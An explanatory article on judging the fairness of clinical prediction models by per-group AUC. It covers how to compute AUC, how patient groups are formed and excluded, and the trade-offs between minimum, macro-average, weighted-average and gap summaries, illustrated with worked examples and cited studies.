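# Minimum, macro-average and worst-group AUC as fairness metrics for predictive models in healthcare

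## What AUC measures and why it is compared between patient groups

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the risk of an outcome such as death, readmission or a heart attack within ten years. A model that works well for patients overall can still work badly for some groups. To check for this, researchers often calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) separately for patients of each race, sex, age band or type of insurance. They then reduce the results to a single figure, usually the lowest group value (the minimum or worst-group AUC) or the unweighted average of the group values (the macro-average AUC), and use it to judge how fair the model is.

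American hospitals now commonly check predictive models for bias, though not necessarily with AUC. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of hospitals had predictive models working with their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 21% did not know whether they had. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

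### A score for the risk of dying in hospital

For more than forty years, intensive care units have used scores to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Two common scores are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score). According to *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025), they are based on chronic illnesses, vital signs, blood tests, the reason for admission and any supportive treatment. One equation combines these into a measure of severity, and another converts that into a probability of death.

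Managers use these scores mainly to compare units. If 35% of a unit's patients died in a year when the score predicted 30%, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.17, and the manager has a reason to look into the quality of care. Moralez and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide who gets a bed or how to treat a particular patient.

Newer models, built with machine learning, are meant to guide patient care more directly. According to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in that field, and the aim is to plan care and start palliative treatment in time. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* proposes monitoring high-risk patients more closely early in the stay and discussing the goals of care later on. A team that prioritizes patients in this way needs the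 model to rank them in roughly the right order.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, audited models of this newer kind for fairness. They trained five neural networks to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care records. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston, and covered 43,005 stays. About 7% of the patients died.

### Counting an AUC by hand

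A case is a patient who has the outcome, here death in hospital, and a non-case is a patient who does not. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who died, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to four who survived.

To act on the scores, a hospital needs a threshold so that staff can treat patients at or above it as high-risk and the rest as low-risk. With a threshold of 0.5, they flag two of the three patients who died as high-risk, so the sensitivity (the share of cases at or above the threshold) is 2/3. They also flag two of the four survivors, so the false positive rate (the share of non-cases at or above the threshold) is 1/2. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the patients who die but also flags more survivors.

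| Threshold | Deaths flagged (sensitivity) | Survivors flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. With seven patients, the curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner (nobody flagged) to the top right (everybody flagged). AUC is the area under the curve. Each of the four survivors adds a column a quarter of the plot wide. The column's height is the share of the three patients who died who had higher scores than that survivor: 1/3 for the survivor at 0.7, 2/3 for the one at 0.5, and 1 for each of the other two. The area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

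Counting pairs gives the same number without any curve. Three deaths and four survivors make twelve pairs. The death at 0.9 outranks all four survivors, the death at 0.6 outranks three of them, and the death at 0.4 outranks two. Nine pairs of twelve are in the right order, and 9/12 is 0.75. A tied pair counts half, so if the second death had scored 0.5 instead of 0.6, the AUC would have been 8.5/12, or about 0.71. In general:

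AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (number of cases × number of non-cases)

An AUC of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor three times out of four. This is different from the model being right about 75% of patients. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The calculation is the same for real data, but with more pairs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which gives 199,640 pairs. The AUC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, the sensitivity was 95% and the false positive rate was 36%.

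### Calibration and protected groups

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be cases. The women in the ADNEX test had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, and the AUC of 0.91 did not reflect this calibration error.

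A protected group consists of patients who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age band or insurance type, on which unequal treatment is a concern. Meng and colleagues drew on the list in a US lending law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to choose ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance type. A list from lending law fits medicine imperfectly, because a protected characteristic can also be a good predictor. Old patients die more often, and Meng and colleagues note that leaving age out would harm the predictions. An auditor can accept a model that uses age and still check whether it predicts as well for old patients as for young ones. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, use the term group fairness for the requirement that some measure of performance be balanced across protected groups.

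A model can perform worse for some patient groups than for others. Chen and colleagues describe a model for acute kidney injury, built from the records of 703,782 adults, that performed worse in women, who made up only 6.38% of the training data. According to *Validation of intensive care unit predictive scoring systems in West Africans*, the existing intensive care scores are based on patients from high-income countries. Calibration can also differ between groups. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which three severity scores, including a version of APACHE, consistently overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. Where hospitals use such a score to ration care in a crisis, this error disadvantages those patients.

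### Why auditors use AUC

One alternative to comparing AUC is to require that the model flag the same share of patients in each group. Meng and colleagues rejected this for mortality prediction because a score that ignored age would overestimate young patients' risk and could lead to unnecessary treatment. They chose AUC for three reasons, which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues had given in nearly the same words in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). Lahoti and colleagues used data on income, law school admission and reoffending, so none of the reasons is specific to medicine, and they may not all apply equally well there.

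AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient because people who use the same model may disagree about where to set one. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. An audit at 10% might not hold at 40%, whereas AUC covers the whole range. But a hospital that uses a model has chosen a threshold, and its patients are affected only by the errors made at that threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that when nobody knows how a model will be used, there is no reason to value one ranking mistake above another, and AUC improves by the same amount whichever mistake a developer corrects. Once the use and the consequences of errors are known, some mistakes matter more. The lack of a threshold is therefore a better reason to use AUC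 for a researcher comparing models than for a hospital that has already chosen its threshold.

One argument for AUC is that accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, can be misleading when outcomes are rare. If 7% of patients die, a model that labels everyone a survivor is 93% accurate but has no clinical value, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* says of such models. Its AUC is 0.5, because every patient has the same score and every pair is therefore tied. The problem with accuracy matters even more when comparing groups. The same model would have an AUC of 0.5 in any group, but it would be 98% accurate where 2% die and 85% accurate where 15% die, a large disparity that has nothing to do with the model's skill.

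For rare outcomes, some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged patients who are cases (precision) against sensitivity. McDermott and colleagues argue against it, partly for fairness reasons. They proved that if cases are rare enough in one group, and the model is well calibrated there, the correction that raises this area most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with case rates of 5% and 1%, selecting by the precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and the AUC of the 1% group fell in the more realistic of two set-ups. Selecting by AUC raised the AUC of both groups. Results on four real data sets were mixed where the groups had similar case rates and matched the theory where the rates were further apart.

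AUC is a sensible choice when cases are rare, but a high AUC does not mean that a model's alerts are worth answering. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn of a patient's decline on an ordinary ward, defined as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Across 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which included such an event, the AUCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.895. When thresholds were set to give all six scores about the same sensitivity, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 6.3% to 17.3%. The Epic Deterioration Index had the lowest share, even though its AUC of 0.808 was well above the 0.757 of the simpler Modified Early Warning Score. Van Calster and colleagues seem right to argue that AUC does not mislead when cases are rare, since it measures only ranking, and that no AUC is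 high enough to label a model useful.

The remaining reason is that AUC reflects both kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. Meng and colleagues say that this "touches on" two popular definitions of fairness: equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in every group, and equalized odds, which also requires the same false positive rate. But two groups with equal AUCs may still have unequal error rates, because different mixtures of the two errors can give the same AUC. Suppose a second model gives the three patients who died scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and leaves the survivors' scores unchanged. Nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order, as with the original model. With the second model, staff can flag two of the three patients who died without a false alarm, compared with one under the original. To flag all three, they must also flag three of the four survivors, compared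 with two under the original. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a high AUC can mask weak sensitivity.

*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT, an American equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on the records of 166,088 patients. The AUC was 0.772 among Black patients, 0.773 among White patients, 0.785 among Asian patients and 0.676 among patients with public insurance. These figures may not mean that the equation works equally well for all three racial groups and poorly for people with public insurance. Wang and colleagues object that each AUC measures only how well the equation ranks patients against members of their own group. There are other reasons for doubt, including the number of cases in each group and how widely the patients' true risks differ. What can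 an auditor conclude from one AUC per group about whether the model performs equally well for all of them?

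## Forming the groups and calculating the summary figures

The choice of groups can determine what an audit finds. An auditor who tested PREVENT by race alone would find little cause for concern. Also grouping patients by insurance type would reveal the low AUC among those with public insurance.

### Choosing the characteristics

Researchers most often group patients by sex and race. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 49 (67%) compared patients by sex, 47 (64%) by race or ethnicity and 26 (36%) by age. Only six (8%) used insurance type, and five each used income and education. Overall, 90% of the studies used a demographic characteristic, 19% a socioeconomic one, 14% a clinical one such as disease status, and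 5% an institutional one such as the make of scanner. No study used disability, although several legal systems protect it, and none used limited English proficiency. The review covers only papers in one database that contain the phrase "bias mitigation", but a wider search seems unlikely to reverse a pattern this strong.

Researchers probably choose groups largely for convenience. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an earlier study of racial categories in fairness research, which found that researchers often justified their categories by what the data contained. That study counted 14 different sets of racial categories in 60 papers, and none matched the US census.

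Patients and staff can name groups that no standard list includes. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering, and identified eleven groups at possible risk. One tool predicts which laboratory tests doctors can skip, and clinicians worried about patients on dialysis, blood thinners or chemotherapy. Another checks electrocardiograms for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers said that a pattern suggesting disease in someone of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. For the third tool, which predicts readmission, participants named patients with limited English, who may return to hospital because they could not follow their discharge instructions.

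Most of these were concerns rather than measurements, so an auditor can use them to decide what to check, not as evidence of a problem. But Mahamadou and colleagues also cite a breast cancer screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age while performing worse in some groups defined by imaging and pathology, which a purely demographic audit would have missed.

Researchers can also search the data for groups in which a model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) did this for a model that detects an enlarged heart. The search produced 15 groups with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.89, and the disparities were larger than those between the usual groups. Such a search will always turn up some groups that look bad by chance, so an auditor needs to confirm them on fresh data. The groups may also be hard to describe to the patients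 in them.

A sensible list of groups for a hospital starts with the protected characteristics the hospital has on record and adds the groups that clinicians and patients name for the particular tool. The auditor should write the list down before seeing any AUC, because choosing the groups afterwards can unintentionally determine the result.

### Intersections and merged categories

Every patient belongs to several groups at once, and a model can perform well in each of two groups but poorly for patients who belong to both. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of mortality prediction in MIMIC-IV, found that conclusions about fairness can change with the metric and with how finely researchers divide the patients.

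For example, Lahoti and colleagues trained a baseline model, without any fairness method, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its AUC was 0.882 for both men and women, 0.894 for White people and 0.919 for Black people. An auditor looking only at these figures would have no reason to worry about Black women, but their AUC was 0.875, lower than the AUC for women or for Black people overall.

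Crossing several attributes soon leaves very few patients in each group. Meng and colleagues used five ethnicity groups, two genders, three marital statuses, four age bands and two insurance types, which make 240 combinations. Their test set, a fifth of all stays, had about 8,600 stays and 640 deaths, so an average combination would have 36 stays and fewer than three deaths. They did not cross their attributes, and most auditors will have to limit themselves to a few intersections they have a particular reason to check.

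Merging categories, by contrast, makes groups larger and can hide a problem inside them. Meng and colleagues merged Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, with Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Of the 18,776 Medicare patients, 9.3% died, compared with 6.3% of the 3,036 Medicaid patients. They also merged divorced patients, of whom 5.9% died, with widowed patients, of whom 9.9% died. Widowed patients are likely to be older, and it is hard to see what unequal treatment they would share with divorced patients.

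The AUC of a merged group mostly reflects its larger subgroup. When Medicare and Medicaid patients are merged, only 1.4% of the pairs of a case and a non-case consist of two Medicaid patients. If the model's AUC among Medicaid patients fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and nothing else changed, the merged group's AUC would fall by less than 0.006. An audit of the merged group would almost certainly miss this, even though the model would rank Medicaid patients no better than chance.

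Merging groups can even produce a higher AUC than the model achieves in any of the original groups. In the income data, the AUC was 0.914 for Black men and 0.875 for Black women, but 0.919 for Black people as a whole. This happened because the merged group also includes pairs of one man and one woman, and the model was better at ordering those.

Merging groups is easy to defend when two codes mean nearly the same thing, such as two names for one insurance plan, but harder when the only reason is to reach a workable size. An auditor who merges for that reason should at least publish the number of patients and cases in each part, so readers can see whose results dominate.

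### Patients whose group is unknown

Many hospital records lack a patient's race or marital status, and researchers usually leave these patients out. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a comparison of fairness methods on ten sets of medical images, excluded images with no record of the relevant characteristic. Meng and colleagues dropped patients with entries such as "None", "Unknown" or "Unable to obtain" from their fairness analysis "to remove uncertainty".

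| Recorded ethnicity | Stays | Deaths | Mortality | Group in the fairness analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29,334 | 1,924 | 6.6% | Yes |
| Unknown | 4,251 | 642 | 15.1% | No |
| Black/African American | 3,942 | 234 | 5.9% | Yes |
| Other | 2,046 | 132 | 6.5% | Yes |
| Hispanic/Latino | 1,512 | 80 | 5.3% | Yes |
| Asian | 1,251 | 104 | 8.3% | Yes |
| Unable to obtain | 601 | 70 | 11.6% | No |
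| American Indian/Alaska Native | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | Not listed |
| All | 43,005 | 3,188 | 7.4% | |

Patients of unknown ethnicity were the second-largest category, with 10% of stays but 20% of deaths. Their 642 deaths exceeded the 552 in the Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian and "other" categories combined. Excluding them and the "unable to obtain" patients removed 712 deaths, or 22% of the total.

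Marital status has the same problem. It was missing for 3,201 stays, and 560 of those patients (17.5%) died. Some patients probably lacked both entries. If Meng and colleagues dropped everyone who lacked either, they excluded between 712 and 1,272 deaths, or 22% to 40% of all deaths in the data.

One plausible explanation is that staff cannot ask questions of patients who arrive unconscious, and some patients die before anyone completes the form. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), a study of 129,633 patients at Stanford, reports that mortality there, as in Boston, was higher in a small group whose race was unknown.

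The exclusion matters for the summary figures because Meng and colleagues found lower AUCs in groups with higher mortality. If that pattern held, the patients of unknown ethnicity might well have had the lowest AUC of any ethnicity category. Nobody calculated their AUC, although a hospital would also use the model on them.

It is better to keep "unknown" as a group and report its AUC next to the others. Its members have a missing form in common rather than a culture or a history of discrimination, so a low AUC would not show which community is badly served, but it would show that the model does poorly at ranking these patients by risk. An auditor may reasonably leave the group out of a minimum meant to describe protected groups, provided that its size, number of cases and AUC appear in the same table.

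### Groups that are too small, or have no cases

Meng and colleagues do not list American Indian and Alaska Native patients as a group, although their ethnicity is known. There were only 68 of them, of whom two died. Other researchers who use MIMIC data have made similar choices. For example, *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) leaves out Native American patients because there were too few, and patients recorded as "Other" because the label is not specific.

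A group this small may not have an AUC. If the group has no cases, there are no pairs to count and the formula gives 0/0. Meng and colleagues chose their test patients at random, so the chance that neither of the two deaths among American Indian patients was in the 20% test set is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The model would then have no AUC for that group.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care data, leaves a group's AUC blank unless the group has both cases and non-cases. This is right, because substituting 0.5 would suggest that the model ranks the group's patients at random, and substituting the overall AUC would suggest that it performs as well for them as it does overall.

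Software that skips blank AUCs will average over the remaining groups. If an auditor repeats the test on several random splits of the data, a small group may therefore count towards the average in some splits but not in others. The auditor should either use the same list of groups throughout, limited to those with cases in every split, or report how often each group dropped out.

A group's AUC can also be too imprecise to use. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, sets a minimum group size and flags smaller groups without testing them. According to its description, this check "does not turn an underpowered estimate into evidence that no disparity exists". The results table should therefore keep a row for each such group, marked "too few to assess", with the counts.

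It makes more sense to set the minimum group size in cases and non-cases than in patients. The MIMIC-IV data include more Hispanic patients than Asian patients (1,512 against 1,251), but fewer of the Hispanic patients died (80 against 104). A rule that counts patients would treat the Hispanic group as better measured, even though it has fewer of the cases on which the AUC depends. The auditor has to choose the minimum in advance and apply it to every model in the comparison.

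### The formulas

Suppose an auditor has formed k groups, where group i has nᵢ patients and an AUC of Aᵢ. Each group's AUC uses only pairs of patients from that group.

| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum AUC | the lowest of A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ |
| Macro-average AUC | (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ) / k |
| Size-weighted average AUC | (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … + nₖAₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) |
| Smallest-group AUC | the AUC of the group with the lowest n |
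| AUC gap | the highest of A₁, …, Aₖ minus the lowest |

In 2020, Lahoti and colleagues reported the minimum, macro-average and smallest-group AUC together, calling them AUC(min), AUC(macro-avg) and AUC(minority). They included the minimum because they aimed to improve results for the worst-off group. Meng and colleagues used all three in the MIMIC-IV audit. The gap in AUC between groups reflects a different idea of fairness, that a model should perform equally well for all groups. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, calls this the "AUC Parity Gap". Zong and colleagues report the gap, the minimum and the overall AUC.

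"Minimum AUC", "worst-group AUC" and "worst-case AUC" normally mean the same thing, and Zong and colleagues use the last two interchangeably. The terms would differ only if a researcher chose the worst group in advance, such as the one with the lowest AUC under the hospital's current model, and used that group in every later comparison. A new model might then raise that group's AUC above another group's, so it would no longer be the minimum.

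"Average" is easier to misread. The "AUC avg" column in Lahoti and colleagues' main results gives the overall AUC, calculated with everyone pooled, while Meng and colleagues use "avg" for the macro-average. The size-weighted average of the group AUCs is a third figure. It differs from the overall AUC because the overall AUC also includes pairs of patients from different groups.

The smallest group does not always have the lowest AUC. On data about law school students, the baseline model of Lahoti and colleagues had an AUC of 0.824 in the smallest group, above the overall AUC of 0.813. The minimum AUC was 0.790, for White women. The smallest-group AUC helps check whether a model performs poorly for a group with little data, but it does not show how low the AUC is in the worst group.

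When researchers train the same model several times and average the results, the minimum AUC also depends on whether they average before or after taking the minimum. Suppose group X has AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90 in two runs, and group Y has 0.88 and 0.84. The minimum is 0.80 in the first run and 0.84 in the second, so the average minimum is 0.82. If the researchers average each group first, they get 0.85 for X and 0.86 for Y, so the minimum is 0.85. The average of the minimums can never be higher than the minimum of the averages, and it is lower whenever different groups come last in different runs.

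This seems to have happened in the income data. Lahoti and colleagues report a minimum of 0.867 over ten runs, yet the lowest average for any group is 0.875, for Black women. The AUC for Black women varied far more from run to run than that of any other group. Both ways of calculating are legitimate, but a difference of 0.008 can change which of two similar models looks fairer, so studies need to state which one they used.

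### One attribute or several

The formulas work for any list of groups, so the result depends on which groups are on the list. Zong and colleagues calculate a separate minimum and gap for age, for sex and for race. Meng and colleagues put all 16 groups on one list and take a single minimum. Lahoti and colleagues use one list of eight groups: two races, two sexes and the four combinations of race and sex.

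The income model shows how much this can matter. All the figures below come from the same eight group AUCs.

| Groups compared | Macro-average | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two races | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.025 |
| Two sexes | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.000 |
| Four combinations of race and sex | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.039 |
| All eight | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.044 |

Adding a group to the list can lower the minimum or widen the gap, but it can never raise the minimum or narrow the gap. A careful auditor who checks 16 groups will therefore tend to report a worse minimum than one who checks only two. Minimums from studies with different lists are not comparable, so a hospital should not use them to choose between vendors' models.

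A single gap over several attributes can also be larger than the gap for any one of them. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports gaps of 0.011 for race and ethnicity, 0.012 for age and 0.030 for insurance, with action required only if a gap exceeded 0.05. Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82 for the two sexes and 0.77 and 0.80 for two types of insurance. The gaps are 0.02 for sex and 0.03 for insurance, so each attribute passes a limit of 0.04. The gap over all four groups is 0.82 minus 0.77, or 0.05, so the model fails. The meaning of this larger gap is not obvious, because the two groups it compares overlap. They might be women and patients on public insurance, many of whom are women.

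The macro-average has a different problem, which is that it counts the same patient several times when the groups come from more than one attribute. With a single attribute, each patient belongs to exactly one group. In the list of Lahoti and colleagues, each patient counts three times (for race, sex and their combination), and in that of Meng and colleagues, five times. Attributes with more categories also get more weight. Ethnicity accounts for 5 of the 16 groups in the MIMIC-IV audit and therefore 31% of the macro-average, while gender accounts for two groups and 12.5%. If Meng and colleagues had used eight age bands instead of four, age would have gone from 25% of the macro-average to 40%, with the same model and patients.

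For these reasons, it is usually better to calculate the macro-average and the gap for one attribute at a time. A minimum across all attributes is easier to justify because it is simply the lowest AUC of any group on the list. But it should be reported with the name of that group and the minimum for each attribute, or readers will not know where the model performs worst.

### Four models compared

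Suppose a hospital is choosing between four models. It has tested them on 10,000 patients, divided into five groups by one attribute. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each AUC is exact.

| Group | Patients | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
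| 4 | 600 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

For model A, the macro-average is (0.86 + 0.85 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.798. The size-weighted average multiplies each AUC by the group's share of the patients: 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.84 + 0.06 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.849. The minimum is 0.60, and the gap is 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26. The same steps for the other models give the following results, with the best figure in each row in bold.

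| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted average | **0.849** | 0.826 | 0.798 | 0.750 |
| Macro-average | 0.798 | **0.808** | 0.790 | 0.750 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.74 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| Smallest-group AUC | 0.60 | 0.74 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 | **0** |

Each of the four models is best on at least one measure. Model A has the highest size-weighted average because group 5, where its AUC is 0.60, has only 2% of the patients and so has little effect on the average. Switching from A to B would raise group 5's AUC by 0.14, which would add 0.003 to the average, but small losses in the other four groups would subtract 0.026.

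In the macro-average, group 5 counts as much as group 1, which is thirty times larger. Group 5's gain of 0.14 therefore outweighs the other groups' combined losses of 0.09, and B ranks first. Going from B to C raises group 5's AUC by only another 0.03 and lowers every other group's by 0.03, so the macro-average falls. Those losses don't affect the minimum as long as group 5 still has the lowest AUC. C has the highest minimum because group 5's AUC is highest under C.

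If we choose among the four models by the smallest gap in AUC between groups, we choose D, which has an AUC of 0.75 in every group. But C has a higher AUC than D in all five groups.

The smallest-group AUC equals the minimum here only because the smallest group happens to have the lowest AUC in models A, B and C, and all five groups tie in model D. If groups 1 and 5 swapped AUCs in model A, the minimum would still be 0.60, but the smallest-group AUC would be 0.86.

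The rules for forming groups can overturn these results. If the hospital had left out groups with fewer than 500 patients, group 5 would be excluded and the minimum for A would rise from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 for B, 0.79 for C and 0.75 for D. Model A would then have the best minimum as well as the best macro-average (0.848), and its gap would shrink from 0.26 to 0.02. The hospital would choose A on nearly every measure, using results that omit the 200 patients for whom it works worst.

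## Choosing between the average, the minimum and the gap

Each of the four models in the last example was best on at least one summary, so a hospital choosing between them has to decide what it wants from a fair model. It could aim for the best result for the average patient, the best average across groups when each group counts equally whatever its size, the best result in the worst-served group, or equal results across groups. This choice is a value judgement that more data would not settle.

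### Two ways of averaging

The size-weighted average counts every patient equally. Someone equally likely to be any of the hospital's 10,000 patients would have the best prospects under model A.

A small group hardly affects the average, as model A shows. If medicine has served such a group badly in the past, a hospital that relies on the average has almost no reason to serve it better.

A defender of averaging can reply by giving worse-off patients more weight, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. In the example, moving from A to B gains 28 for group 5 (0.14 × 200) and loses 256 for everyone else, if we multiply each change in AUC by the number of patients in the group. B is better only if a patient in group 5 counts more than nine times as much as a patient in another group. For C to beat B, that patient would have to count more than 49 times as much. These ratios are rough, because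 a 0.01 rise in AUC does not always benefit patients by the same amount.

The macro-average counts every group equally, which makes most sense for a researcher who wants to know how well a method works across different kinds of patients. Group sizes in the test data depend on which hospital supplied the records, and a small minority in one city may be the majority in another.

The macro-average gives equal weight to groups rather than people, so dividing a group in two doubles its weight relative to the others, and it is hard to see why it should. A high AUC in one group can also offset a low one in another. If model A's AUC rose by 0.04 in groups 1 to 4 and fell by 0.10 in group 5, the macro-average would rise by 0.012, even though the model would rank the patients in group 5 no better than chance. Fixing the groups in advance stops anyone from dividing them to suit the result, but it does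 not prevent this offsetting, so the lowest group AUC should be reported alongside the macro-average.

### The minimum

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Lahoti and colleagues turned this into a rule for models, known as max-min, which selects the model whose worst-off group has the highest utility, measured by AUC. Nobody knows the highest minimum AUC that a model could reach, so Zong and colleagues treat whichever of two models has the higher minimum as fairer.

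The case for this rule is strong when one group's AUC is very low. A score with an AUC of 0.60 is little help in prioritizing patients, whereas few clinicians would notice the difference between 0.83 and 0.86. The rule also permits inequality between groups. Lahoti and colleagues point out that parity, the goal of equal results, can be reached by worsening results for the better-served groups as well as by improving them for the others, and they consider this often unreasonable in healthcare.

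The rule becomes harder to defend when the worst group is already close to the rest. Moving from B to C helps each of the 200 patients in group 5 a little and hurts each of the other 9,800 about as much. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, while a risk score is only one of many things that affect a patient's care. The group with the lowest AUC may not be badly off in any other way, and could consist of wealthy old people whose deaths are hard to predict.

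Setting a floor is one way to keep the concern for the worst group without going to this extreme. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) propose "minimum rate constraints", which require each group to reach an acceptable level of some measure, such as sensitivity. On income data, they raised the share of women whom a model classified as high earners until it matched the share of men, without changing the men's results. This reduced accuracy more than the usual methods, which reach parity partly by lowering the men's share.

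A hospital could apply the same idea to AUC. With a floor of 0.70, models B, C and D are all acceptable, and B has the highest averages of the three. With a floor of 0.75, only C and D remain, and C is better. Because the floor can change which model is chosen, the hospital should set it on clinical grounds before it sees the results.

### The gap and levelling down

The AUC gap measures only how much AUC differs between groups, so it is zero for a perfect model and also for one that ranks patients at random in every group. A developer could reduce model A's gap from 0.26 to zero by adding random noise to the scores of groups 1 to 4 until their AUCs also fell to 0.60. This is known as levelling down, because it makes predictions worse for the better-served groups without improving them for anyone else.

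Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. To reduce the difference, the developers first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those about whom the system was least certain. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which is a reasonable trade. At some point, reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many false alarms. If a difference in sensitivity remains, the developers can remove it only by moving some white patients from high to low risk. Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

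Developers can unintentionally narrow the gap by making one group worse off. A requirement of equal sensitivity doesn't set the level, which could be 90% in both groups or 40% in both. Software usually selects the most accurate model that meets the requirement. The solution that loses the least accuracy is to change the least certain classifications in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on their standard examples, and both brought the groups closer together in this way. If a developer reports only the remaining gap, readers can't tell which group was made worse off.

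Philosophers use levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. A city could end unequal access to public housing by abolishing public housing, and a strict egalitarian would have to call that an improvement. The intuition behind the objection is that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians reply that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can see something good in a smaller gap and still reject a change that harms some people and helps no one. This seems a good reply, but it means accepting that narrowing the gap is not the only goal.

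Medicine has particular reasons to reject levelling down. Zong and colleagues argue that reducing performance for the sake of parity can violate two basic principles of medical ethics, beneficence (the duty to do patients good) and non-maleficence (the duty not to harm them). A correct prediction for one patient also takes nothing away from another. A doctor could not justify knowingly using a worse test on one patient to make the result as unreliable as another patient's.

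The conflict is sharpest when the outcome is harder to predict in one group, for instance because its measurements are noisier. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, 2023) notes that developers can then equalize performance on the existing data only by levelling down. They may need better data instead.

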